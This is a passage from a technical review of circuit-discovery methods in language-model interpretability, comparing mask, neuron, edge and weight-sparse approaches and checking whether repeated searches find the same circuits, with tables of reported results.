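Much of the reported sparsity in neurons comes from removing whole blocks. On IOI, half of the hidden neurons disappear with the six removed MLP blocks. The finer masks account for the rest, and their effect is easier to see inside the components that survive:

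| Task | Heads kept | Channels kept in those heads | MLP blocks kept | Hidden neurons kept in those blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 34 | 65% | 6 | 53% |
| Gendered pronouns | 32 | 61% | 3 | 36% |
| Greater-than | 9 | 76% | 6 | 18% |

The neuron masks are most useful on greater-than, where more than four fifths of the hidden neurons in the surviving blocks can take their corrupted values, which a search over whole MLP blocks could not have found. The IOI circuit still has 9,735 hidden neurons, too many for a person to study one by one. Haider and colleagues report how many neurons survive in each layer but do not examine what any of them respond to.

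Haider and colleagues also acknowledge that their masks cannot show which of the surviving nodes exchange information or in which direction.

### Two circuits for the same task

The December version concluded that all MLP blocks are essential for IOI. The revised circuit does without half of them:

| IOI circuit | Heads kept | MLP blocks kept | MLP hidden neurons kept | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
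| December 2025 | 21 | 12 | 24,564 | 0.600 |
| Revision | 34 | 6 | 9,735 | 0.466 |

The new penalty weights probably explain much of this change, because they rewarded removing a block far more than the old ones did. The blocks had seemed essential when removing them earned little reward. A finding about which size of unit a task depends on may therefore partly reflect the penalty weight the researcher chose for each size.

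The December circuit also keeps heads only in the first layer and the last three, so it contains none of the four S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. Yet its logit difference is 3.20, slightly above the full model's 3.18.

The search may have removed the S-Inhibition heads because of the corrupted prompts Haider and colleagues used, which were of the same type as the clean ones but had a different correct answer. If the repeated name stood in the same place in both, the removed heads would still send the right position signal, which matters more than the name itself. The search could then discard these heads without harm, even though the model relies on them.

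### Larger models

In Llama models, the six-level masks also kept few heads but most MLP blocks:

| Model and task | Heads kept | MLP blocks kept | MLP hidden neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 58 of 512 | 12 of 16 | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, pronouns | 32 of 512 | 10 of 16 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 92 of 1,024 | 23 of 32 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pronouns | 56 of 1,024 | 19 of 32 | 19% |

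Haider and colleagues looked at which name each of the 58 heads in the 1-billion-parameter model's IOI circuit attends to, and estimated how much each head's output directly adds to the right name's lead over the repeated one. They found heads that attend to the right name and raise its score, and they conclude that the circuit has much the same roles as the one found by hand in GPT-2.

The evidence for heads that inhibit the repeated name is weaker. Haider and colleagues assign this role to heads that reduce the correct name's lead, but suppressing the repeated name would increase that lead. Measuring direct effects would also miss heads that, like the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2, work mainly by changing where other heads attend.

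On greater-than, the GPT-2-XL circuit keeps attention in only four of the model's 48 layers, with a divergence of just 0.0047. Haider and colleagues see this as evidence that the computation is highly localised. That may be true of the layers, but the circuit keeps all 25 heads in each of the four, and about 97% of their channels, whereas nine heads were enough in GPT-2 small. Because the head masks removed nothing within these layers, the search does not show whether all 100 heads matter.

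### Memory and time

Haider and colleagues measured memory use on GPT-2 small with a batch size of 32. Their method used 6.3 GB, compared with 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning and 72.8 GB for attribution patching. It uses less memory than Edge Pruning despite training more masks (about 55,000 versus about 32,000) because it stores fewer activations. Node masks don't need the list of separate outputs that edge masks require.

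The evidence on time is less clear. The IOI search makes 500 passes over 200 examples, or about 3,100 steps of 32 examples, and Edge Pruning takes 3,000 steps. Any saving in time must therefore come from faster steps. Haider and colleagues do not say whether they measured the baselines' running times or copied them. They ran their searches on an A100 GPU and moved baselines that needed more memory to an H100, so even measured times would not be directly comparable.

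### Pruning edges afterwards

The revision adds an experiment that prunes edges after the node search has finished:

| Task | Stage | Edges removed | Accuracy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Nodes only | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.644 |
| | Then edges | 97.1% | 96.1% | 0.626 |
| Gendered pronouns | Nodes only | 95.2% | 93.4% | 0.351 |
| | Then edges | 98.8% | 97.6% | 0.371 |

The node search had already removed most edges, so the gains of 3.7 and 3.6 percentage points amount to 56% of the remaining edges on IOI and 75% on gendered pronouns. Most connections between the surviving components were therefore unnecessary.

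Pruning edges on the smaller graph also takes little extra memory. It used 1.3 GB more than the node search on IOI and slightly less on gendered pronouns. Haider and colleagues say that the combined method removes more edges than the baselines, but their own figures do not support this. DiscoGP removed 98.49% of edges on IOI, and Edge Pruning removed 98.88% on gendered pronouns.

The IOI circuits in this experiment are not especially faithful. Their logit differences are 7.92 before edge pruning and 6.45 after it, both more than twice the 3.18 that the December version gives for the full model. If Haider and colleagues measured all three the same way, the circuits favour the right name much more strongly than the model does.

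### Scoring components and neurons with the same method

Haider and colleagues train masks at all levels together, so their results do not show how a search over neurons alone compares with one over components. Seth and colleagues made this comparison on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B with their CircuitKIT toolkit. They used two kinds of gradient score and kept 70% of the units each time.

The simpler score, attribution patching, uses only the gradient at the clean values. The other averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values, a technique called integrated gradients. Averaging gives both inputs of the OR gate a positive score because the gradient is not zero closer to the corrupted values.

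Seth and colleagues then tested each circuit with corrupted activations and with zeros in place of the removed parts (a faithfulness of 1 matches the full model):

| Gradient | Units | Faithfulness, corrupted | Faithfulness, zeros | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Heads and MLP blocks | 0.958 | 0.215 | 82 s |
| Single | Neurons | 0.893 | −0.350 | 77 s |
| Averaged | Heads and MLP blocks | 1.000 | 0.346 | 140 s |
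| Averaged | Neurons | 1.000 | 0.241 | 147 s |

Scoring neurons takes about as long as scoring components, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. But the finer circuits are no more faithful, and with a single gradient and zero ablation, the neuron circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one. Seth and colleagues ran each search only once, and they fixed the share of units kept, so the experiment does not show whether a circuit of neurons could be smaller.

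The word "neuron" is ambiguous here too. By default, CircuitKIT counts the values an MLP block reads from and adds to the residual stream, but another setting counts hidden neurons. The experiment used hidden neurons. The model has 131,072 of them, but the reported total is 1,179,648 units. The difference is exactly 2,048 units, the width of the residual stream, for each of the 512 heads. Each head has only 64 output channels, which determine all 2,048 values, so nearly nine tenths of the "neurons" are head output values that are not independent of each other.

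Neuron scores can also guide pruning, because pruning software can remove individual MLP neurons. Seth and colleagues used scores from several searches to prune 30% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested it on yes-or-no questions. Pruning with a trained mask preserved 98.6% of the original accuracy, compared with 57.1% for integrated gradients and 51.9% for random pruning. Across ten scoring methods, those that found more faithful circuits tended to preserve less accuracy when used for pruning (rank correlation −0.78). This result covers one model and one task, but it suggests that a faithful circuit can be a poor guide to which neurons can be removed.

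### The cost of connecting neurons

Masks on neurons are affordable, but masks on the connections between neurons would be far more numerous. In GPT-2 small, the counts are:

| Candidate units | Number |
|---|---|
| Edges between heads and MLP blocks | 32,491 |
| Nodes at six levels | 55,464 |
| Connections between output coordinates of attention and MLP blocks | about 163 million |
| Connections between hidden neurons in different MLP blocks | about 623 million |

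Edge Pruning would need a mask for each connection and a separate input for each receiving neuron. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried CircuitLasso, which takes less compute. It records activations on many prompts and fits a linear formula that predicts each later activation from earlier ones, without training masks or removing anything from the model. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to exactly zero, and the rest become the circuit's edges. Yin and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the output coordinates in the third row of the table.

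With M recorded examples, L places in the model, d neurons at each place and a numerical tolerance ε, the cost grows in proportion to

M · L(L − 1) · d² / (2√ε).

The L(L − 1)/2 counts pairs of places, and d² counts the possible connections in each pair. Integrated gradients instead requires extra runs of the whole model, whose cost rises with the length of the prompt. For prompts much shorter than d, Yin and colleagues calculate that their method is cheaper when the number of tokens exceeds

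L(L − 1) / (24 · S · (2 + f) · √ε),

where S is the number of layers and f is how many times wider the MLP's hidden layer is than the residual stream. For GPT-2 small with 24 places, this comes to 0.32/√ε. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the prompt needs more than 32 tokens, longer than a typical IOI sentence. The formula ignores constant factors, so the threshold is only a rough guide, but it shows that the regression is not always cheaper.

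In practice it was faster. Yin and colleagues compared the methods on 16 small transformers with known circuits and one IOI model. They counted errors as missing edges plus wrongly included ones:

| Method | Mean errors | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 s |
| Integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s |

CircuitLasso is three times as fast as integrated gradients and about as accurate, but neither is very accurate. The 16 known circuits have 2 to 8 edges each, so an empty circuit would have 3.3 errors on average. CircuitLasso makes about 2.3 errors on the same models and misses more than half of the true edges. The known circuits also connect whole components, so the test does not show whether the individual connections between neurons are right.

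Yin and colleagues did not test CircuitLasso against trained masks. They acknowledge that masks are trained to optimise faithfulness directly, while CircuitLasso's regression only finds activations that vary together.

They also doubt that neurons are the best unit for explanation, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They prefer features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features, drawn from a large set, that are easier to interpret. For GPT-2 small, their autoencoders have 32,768 features per layer, which allows about a billion connections between two neighbouring layers.

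The resulting circuits are easier to read. One path follows a feature for words ending in "-self" through five layers. But the regression also linked that feature to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two kinds of words often occur in the same sentences. To test whether the link is causal, one could ablate the hunger feature and check whether the "-self" feature changes.

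## Models trained so that single weights can serve as edges

Tracing connections between individual neurons in GPT-2 small takes a lot of work because almost every neuron can affect almost every later one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided this problem by training small transformers on Python code and forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero, which removes most of the connections.

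In these models, a node is a hidden neuron of an MLP block, a channel of a head's queries, keys or values, or a residual channel (a coordinate of the residual stream) at the point where a block reads from or writes to it. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. The smallest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has three nodes and two edges.

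### Too many weights per neuron

A hidden neuron in GPT-2 small reads all 768 residual channels and writes to all 768, so it has 1,536 edges by this definition. Suppose a circuit keeps 100 neurons from one block, 100 channels that they read and 100 that they write to. Each neuron has a weight for each of these 200 channels, so the circuit has 20,000 edges. If only one weight in 1,000 were nonzero, and the nonzero weights were scattered at random, the same nodes would have about 20 edges.

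Removing weights from a finished model leaves far too many for single weights to serve as edges, as DiscoGP's IOI circuit of 1.5 million weights showed. GPT-2's training didn't limit how many weights it used, so nothing kept its computation compact. Training a model to have few nonzero weights discourages it from spreading one concept over many neurons or channels, because that takes more weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes neurons as having thousands of connections in a dense network and a few dozen in a sparse one.

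### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues train with an ordinary optimiser, but after each step they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end, including the token embeddings. The zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a weight can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough.

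They also tried the hard concrete method of Louizos and colleagues for this step. It gave slightly higher loss at every sparsity level.

Two other changes make the models easier to interpret. The models keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each node location. They also include a dense table that adjusts the prediction based only on the current token. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow each other.

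### Masks on nodes, size in edges

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=".

The search trains one number τ per node, clamped to between −1 and 1. The mask is 1 if τ is positive and 0 otherwise, and it applies to every prompt and every token position. As in DiscoGP, the backward pass replaces the gradient of this step function with the slope of a sigmoid:

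sigmoid(τ/T) · (1 − sigmoid(τ/T))/T,

where T is a temperature. At T = 1, the slope is 0.25 at τ = 0 and still about 0.20 at either end of the allowed range. A closed mask therefore keeps receiving a gradient and can open again. Unlike DiscoGP, the search adds no random noise at each step.

The search minimises the task's cross-entropy plus a fixed penalty for each open mask. It sets each removed node to its average value over the whole training distribution, which removes even information that all of the task's prompts share. Interchange ablation would miss the part of the set-or-string circuit that copies the variable's name, because both prompts in a pair use the same name.

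After training, Gao and colleagues search for the number of nodes that gives a loss of exactly 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. They also rescale and shift the circuit's final logits to reach this target, but they are unsure whether that is legitimate in general.

The search selects nodes, but the reported size is the number of nonzero weights between them. As with the node circuits discussed earlier, this count may include weights that the task does not need. Gao and colleagues would prefer to prune edges directly, but they pruned nodes because that is simpler to compute.

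### Sixteen times fewer edges

At the same pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse models have roughly one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model, across a range of target losses. Gao and colleagues tuned the circuit search separately for each model and task, with 256 runs for each, so poor settings for the dense model are unlikely to explain the gap.

Part of the gap in circuit size between sparse and dense models comes from counting edges. In a dense model, a weight connects every pair of nodes that could be connected, so even a circuit with few nodes has many edges. A later replication suggests that this doesn't explain the whole gap. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) counted nodes instead, using models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions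 from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the tasks collapsed. The circuits are therefore necessary as well as sufficient, but this does not guarantee that they contain everything relevant, as with DiscoGP's completeness loss.

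Making a model sparser without changing its size shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves prediction. Longer training also improves prediction but generally makes the circuits larger.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. It has two steps:

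1. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes positive at either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The final token attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

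Variation in the head's query hardly matters. When Gao and colleagues set the query to a constant on all kinds of text, the model's loss rose less than a fifth as much as when they set it to zero.

An edge circuit in GPT-2 small could show that a head reads the first MLP block through its keys and values. In Gao and colleagues' circuit, the keys and values carry separate signals from separate neurons, and a person can identify each signal. One of the circuit's output nodes also has the same meaning outside the task. Across the training data, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this node as a good example, and other nodes have less clear meanings.

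Gao and colleagues also counted all the edges connected to the circuit's main components, including edges to parts of the model that do other things. The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because there are so few edges, they think someone might have been able to find this circuit by following weights, without knowing the task in advance.

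### Counting brackets by averaging

In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". It needs to know how many lists are open, and it estimates this in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which feed one value channel in an attention head. This channel detects opening brackets.
2. The head attends equally to all earlier tokens, so its output is the detector's average over the text so far. It writes this average to a channel that stands for list depth.
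3. A head two layers later uses the depth as its query. If the depth is high enough, the head switches on and raises the score of "]]".

Because the model averages the detector's output over the text instead of counting opening brackets, it should misclassify some long nested lists. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. In a text of 10 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens but still has two opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should classify it as flat.

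Gao and colleagues tested this on the full model and found that it wrongly closes long nested lists with a single bracket. The errors follow the depth channel's activation. They could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. The long-list error also appears in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar average, though nobody traced their circuits to check.

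The prediction is good evidence for the explanation because it concerns prompts outside the set used to find the circuit. A failure that depends on list length is also harder to guess without a circuit than the attack Wang and colleagues devised for IOI.

The explanation leaves out more than the one for strings does. It covers six channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The circuit includes another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 more edges, that the explanation doesn't cover.

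### Work by hand

Gao and colleagues explained three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took about a researcher-day to explain. The third tracks the type of a variable. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a second head later uses the name to find that place and fetch the type. The circuit's seven channels have 100 edges in total.

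The search also leaves some nodes that hardly affect the result, which Gao and colleagues removed by hand. In the bracket circuit, two attention layers write nearly the same depth signal to the same channel, so the researchers also deleted the second layer's contribution and scaled up the first to compensate. To check that the second signal was redundant, they replaced it in the full model with a linear function of the first. This raised the loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the second signal to zero. The check is reassuring, but they warn that rescaling can hide real complexity if people use it freely.

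### Circuits that work differently from the model

Drori found the extracted circuits easy to interpret but doubted that they describe what the sparse models do. In one test, the circuit had to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes, so the search does find smaller circuits for tasks the model can already do. But, as with masks on random networks, the search can evidently build a behaviour that the model lacks.

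In other cases the circuit did a real task, but by a different method from the full model's. One pronoun circuit used a head that, in the full model, attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to everything, and the circuit succeeded only because the remaining value nodes respond to names and little else. Drori also found nodes whose meaning changed, including one that was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the circuit.

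The circuits could also generalise differently from the full model. In a simplified IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people, and the search used only prompts with one man and one woman. A circuit can solve those prompts by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. On prompts where both people have the same gender, only the first method works, and the full model was right 81% of the time. Many of the 77 searches that reached the target loss produced circuits that almost always failed on these prompts.

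One likely cause is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each block and before the output. Removing most nodes shrinks the stream, so the final normalisation amplifies what remains. A few nodes that each contribute slightly to the right answer can then be enough to produce it. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger, though they did not always generalise better.

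These results do not apply directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues. Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful but would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori also criticizes the search for circuits, not the training method. Gao and colleagues checked their bracket explanation against the intact model, a test that the circuits in Drori's examples would probably have failed. But they explained only three circuits this closely, while the sixteenfold reduction is an average over 20 tasks. That average could partly reflect how easily the search finds shortcuts in each kind of model.

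Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which each removed node takes values from random text instead of its average. A comment under Drori's post suggests ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the removed nodes instead. A circuit that works only because the effects of the missing nodes happen to cancel out would fail this test.

### What a single weight is for

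A weight is more useful as an edge if it has a describable purpose of its own. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether individual weights have such a purpose, without choosing a task. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One rule picks out the words "import" and "from".

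They then deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If CE₀ is the intact model's loss, CE₁ the loss with the weight deleted everywhere and CE_f the loss with it restored only where the rule applies, the rule's recovery is

1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/(CE₁ − CE₀).

A good rule has a recovery near 1, and restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply should recover almost nothing. A rule passes if the first figure is at least 0.75 and the second at most 0.25, and if it covers no more than half of the text. These are the shares of nonzero weights with rules that passed reliably on ten new samples of text:

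| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text, so the difference between them comes from sparsity. The percentages mean less because they depend on which language model writes the rules, though the order of the four models stays the same whichever one is used.

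Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Some may have a function that a rule about nearby tokens cannot express. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Single weights sometimes reveal more than a neuron would. One neuron in the model of Gao and colleagues responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

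### The price of sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense model. Graphics processors get most of their speed from hardware that multiplies solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, this hardware performs about 989 trillion operations per second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered, so the fast hardware would spend nearly all its time multiplying zeros. Training is also inefficient because the optimiser still computes gradients for all the weights, and many neurons end up permanently inactive.

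Gao and colleagues have also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists unstable training and poor scaling as the method's main limits. Weight-level circuits can explain the models people use only if they come from dense models or at least resemble the circuits inside them.

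### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues tried to link dense and sparse models with bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a pair of maps before every attention and MLP block. One map converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse.

Training the maps only to predict activations would not ensure that the two models compute in the same way. The training therefore also runs hybrid models, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalises the KL divergence between each hybrid's output and the dense model's. With L crossing points there are 2ᴸ ways to mix the layers, so the training uses only hybrids that cross once.

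A researcher can then pick a node in the sparse circuit, change it and carry the change over to the dense model:

change in dense activations = s · (a′ − a) · r.

Here a is the node's activation on the actual prompt, a′ is its activation on the alternative prompt, r is the bridge's vector for that node, and s is a strength between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues applied this change to a node that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. On a prompt with a double quotation mark, the change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. Changing a second node, which marks lines that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

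The dense model therefore holds this information in a direction that the bridge can find, but this does not show that the model processes the information through the same edges. The experiment covers two hand-picked nodes and one four-layer dense model, and Gao and colleagues call it preliminary.

Without bridges, there is little reason to expect a sparse model's circuit to match a dense one's part for part. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They grouped each circuit's connections by layer and type of component, then compared the ten strongest groups. Between a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero, the overlap was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.155 for random selection. In an example they drew, however, both models followed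 the same broad route from reading the premises to writing the answer, using different components. A sparse model might therefore reveal a dense model's general method without revealing its wiring. (Sheng and Fu use "bridge nodes" for something unrelated, the parts of a circuit that only combined tasks need.)

### Sparse edges from existing weights

Another way to get weight-level edges is to rewrite a dense model's weight matrices. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix W as a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. This creates a new set of units between A and B. Unit i reads from the few inputs with nonzero entries in column i of A and writes to the few outputs with nonzero entries in row i of B. Each nonzero entry is an edge.

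The sparsity matters as well as the new units. When Yan and colleagues factored a matrix exactly but without zeros, circuits needed more edges to preserve the same behaviour.

They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and compared the result with a model trained sparse from the start. Both had 26.77 million nonzero weights:

| Model | Training text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
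| Factored GPT-2 small | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Factored, then fine-tuned | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Trained sparse | 2.88 billion tokens | 3.45 |

The fine-tuned version matches the sparse model after training on less than 1% as much text, not counting the text used to train the original GPT-2. On the greater-than and gendered-pronoun tasks, the two models have circuits of similar size and quality. On IOI and the docstring task, the factored model's circuits were necessary but the sparse model's were not, since removing them barely hurt its performance or even improved it.

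This is a weak test of Gao and colleagues' approach, because with 26.77 million nonzero weights the model is only about 68% sparse, and Yan and colleagues switched off the limit on activations. In Yan and colleagues' own method, factoring alone raises the loss, and the fine-tuning that lowers it again changes the weights, so a circuit in the fine-tuned model may differ from the one in GPT-2.

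## Whether repeated searches find the same circuit at each granularity

Most of the circuits described so far come from a single search. If a second search on the same model and task returns different units, an explanation of the first circuit may cover only one of many that would have passed the same tests. Three papers from 2026 report large-scale repeated searches with units of different sizes, and two of them reach conclusions that seem to conflict.

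### How much overlap to expect by chance

All three papers measure overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. What a given overlap means depends on how much of the model the circuits keep. Two random circuits that each keep a share p of the units have an expected overlap of about

p/(2 − p).

If two searches each kept a random 70% of the units, their circuits would overlap by about 54%, measured as intersection over union. The overlap would be about 5% if they each kept 10%, and 1.5% if they each kept 3%. Searches over small units usually keep a smaller share of them, so raw overlap tends to fall as units get finer, even if the searches agree just as well relative to chance.

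### Components and neurons across prompts

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares two sizes of unit in Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3-4B. One search covered attention heads and MLP blocks, and the other only hidden MLP neurons. The six tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

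For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the top 10% of units by gradient score as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit contained the units found in at least half of the prompt circuits. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, the researchers zeroed a task's own circuit, then the circuits of the other five tasks. The gap is the extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit.

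| Scoring method | Units | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Integrated gradients | Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Relevance patching | Heads and MLP blocks | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Relevance patching | Neurons | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

(Relevance patching needs only one backward pass, with modified rules for the nonlinear steps.)

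The component circuits are consistent across prompts partly because they are much the same for every task. With integrated gradients, the component circuits of two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits share 17 components, including 14 MLP blocks, which is half of the model's MLP blocks. A block used in every task will appear in the circuit for every prompt, so its presence explains little about any one task. When two tasks' circuits were compared, removing the components found in only one of them usually reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on that circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

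A consistency of 3.9% is far above chance. Llama-3.2-3B has 229,376 hidden neurons, so each prompt's circuit, the top tenth, has about 22,900, and 3.9% of those is roughly 900. If each circuit were a random tenth instead, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 prompts. The recurring neurons also matter on most tasks, since removing them lowered accuracy by about 51 points more than removing as many random neurons. Removing them had no effect on IOI, which is unsurprising because that task relies heavily on attention heads, and the neuron search did not include any.

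The two levels therefore differ in what they cover as well as in size. Searching attention-head channels as well as MLP neurons might give different results. The small specificity gap for components is also hard to interpret if removing any task's circuit damages the model so badly that every task fails. Removing the same number and type of components at random did less harm on most tasks, so general damage is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

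The paper also tested features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B. They were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so using units that are easier to interpret did not remove the trade-off in that model.

The circuits depended heavily on the scoring method. For the same task, the two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23 with components and 0.16 with neurons. Relative to chance, the methods agreed much better on neurons, since the median consistencies suggest a chance overlap of roughly 0.04 to 0.09 for components and 0.002 to 0.004 for neurons.

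### Edges, components and neurons on one scale

A fair comparison between granularities requires a common measure of size. Mueller and colleagues provide one in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025). The benchmark's circuit part covers four models and four tasks, according to *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a competition based on the benchmark.

The benchmark tests each search at several circuit sizes. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges, the two scores are

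CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. A high CPR means that the circuits do the task well, and a low CMD means that they match the full model. A circuit that outdoes the model improves the first score and worsens the second.

To place other units on this scale, the benchmark converts them to edges. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that a node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a neuron, meaning one coordinate of a component's output, counts as that number divided by the width of the residual stream. A head in the sixth layer of GPT-2 small has 224 outgoing edges, so it counts as 224 edges, and each of its 768 output coordinates counts as about 0.29. Ten coordinates therefore count as about three edges, but they carry a small part of the head's output to all 224 destinations, whereas three edges carry the whole output to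 three of them.

The conversion is reasonable, but it counts a node circuit as including connections that the task may not need. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that a version of integrated gradients has the best average result on the benchmark. This result ranks search methods, so it does not settle which unit is best.

Neither score measures repeatability, because two runs could return different circuits with equally good curves. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the benchmark to test relevance patching on nodes and edges, and averages the scores over three random seeds. That average can be stable even if the selected edges differ between seeds. One of the competition entry's methods addresses this problem by resampling the data and keeping edges whose scores are consistently positive.

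### Pushing two searches apart

Chen and colleagues set out to find edge circuits that differ as much as possible. They ran DiscoGP on the edges of GPT-2 small, then searched again with an extra penalty on the edges of the first circuit, R:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ sigmoid(l_e), summed over the edges e in R.

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model and sigmoid(l_e) is the probability that edge e stays open. The second search can still reuse an edge, but only if doing so lowers the other losses enough.

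On IOI, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both scored 100% with everything else set to zero. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On grammar and docstring tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%, and every circuit scored above 91%.

Without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5% on IOI and by 20% to 26% on the other tasks. Yu and colleagues found edge overlaps of 15% to 21% between circuits for different grammar tasks, but they had no such baseline for comparison. Although the two studies set up their searches differently, circuits for two grammar tasks seem to differ only slightly more than two circuits for the same task. The edges selected in a single run are therefore weak evidence of what distinguishes one grammar task from another.

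Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches per task and repeated other methods on IOI with different seeds or, for ACDC, with the heads of each layer in a different order:

| Search on IOI | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP | 987 | 20 | 6,560 |
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 |
| ACDC, interchange ablation | 353 | 174 | 608 |
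| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning, KL loss | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning, task loss | 320 | 35 | 644 |

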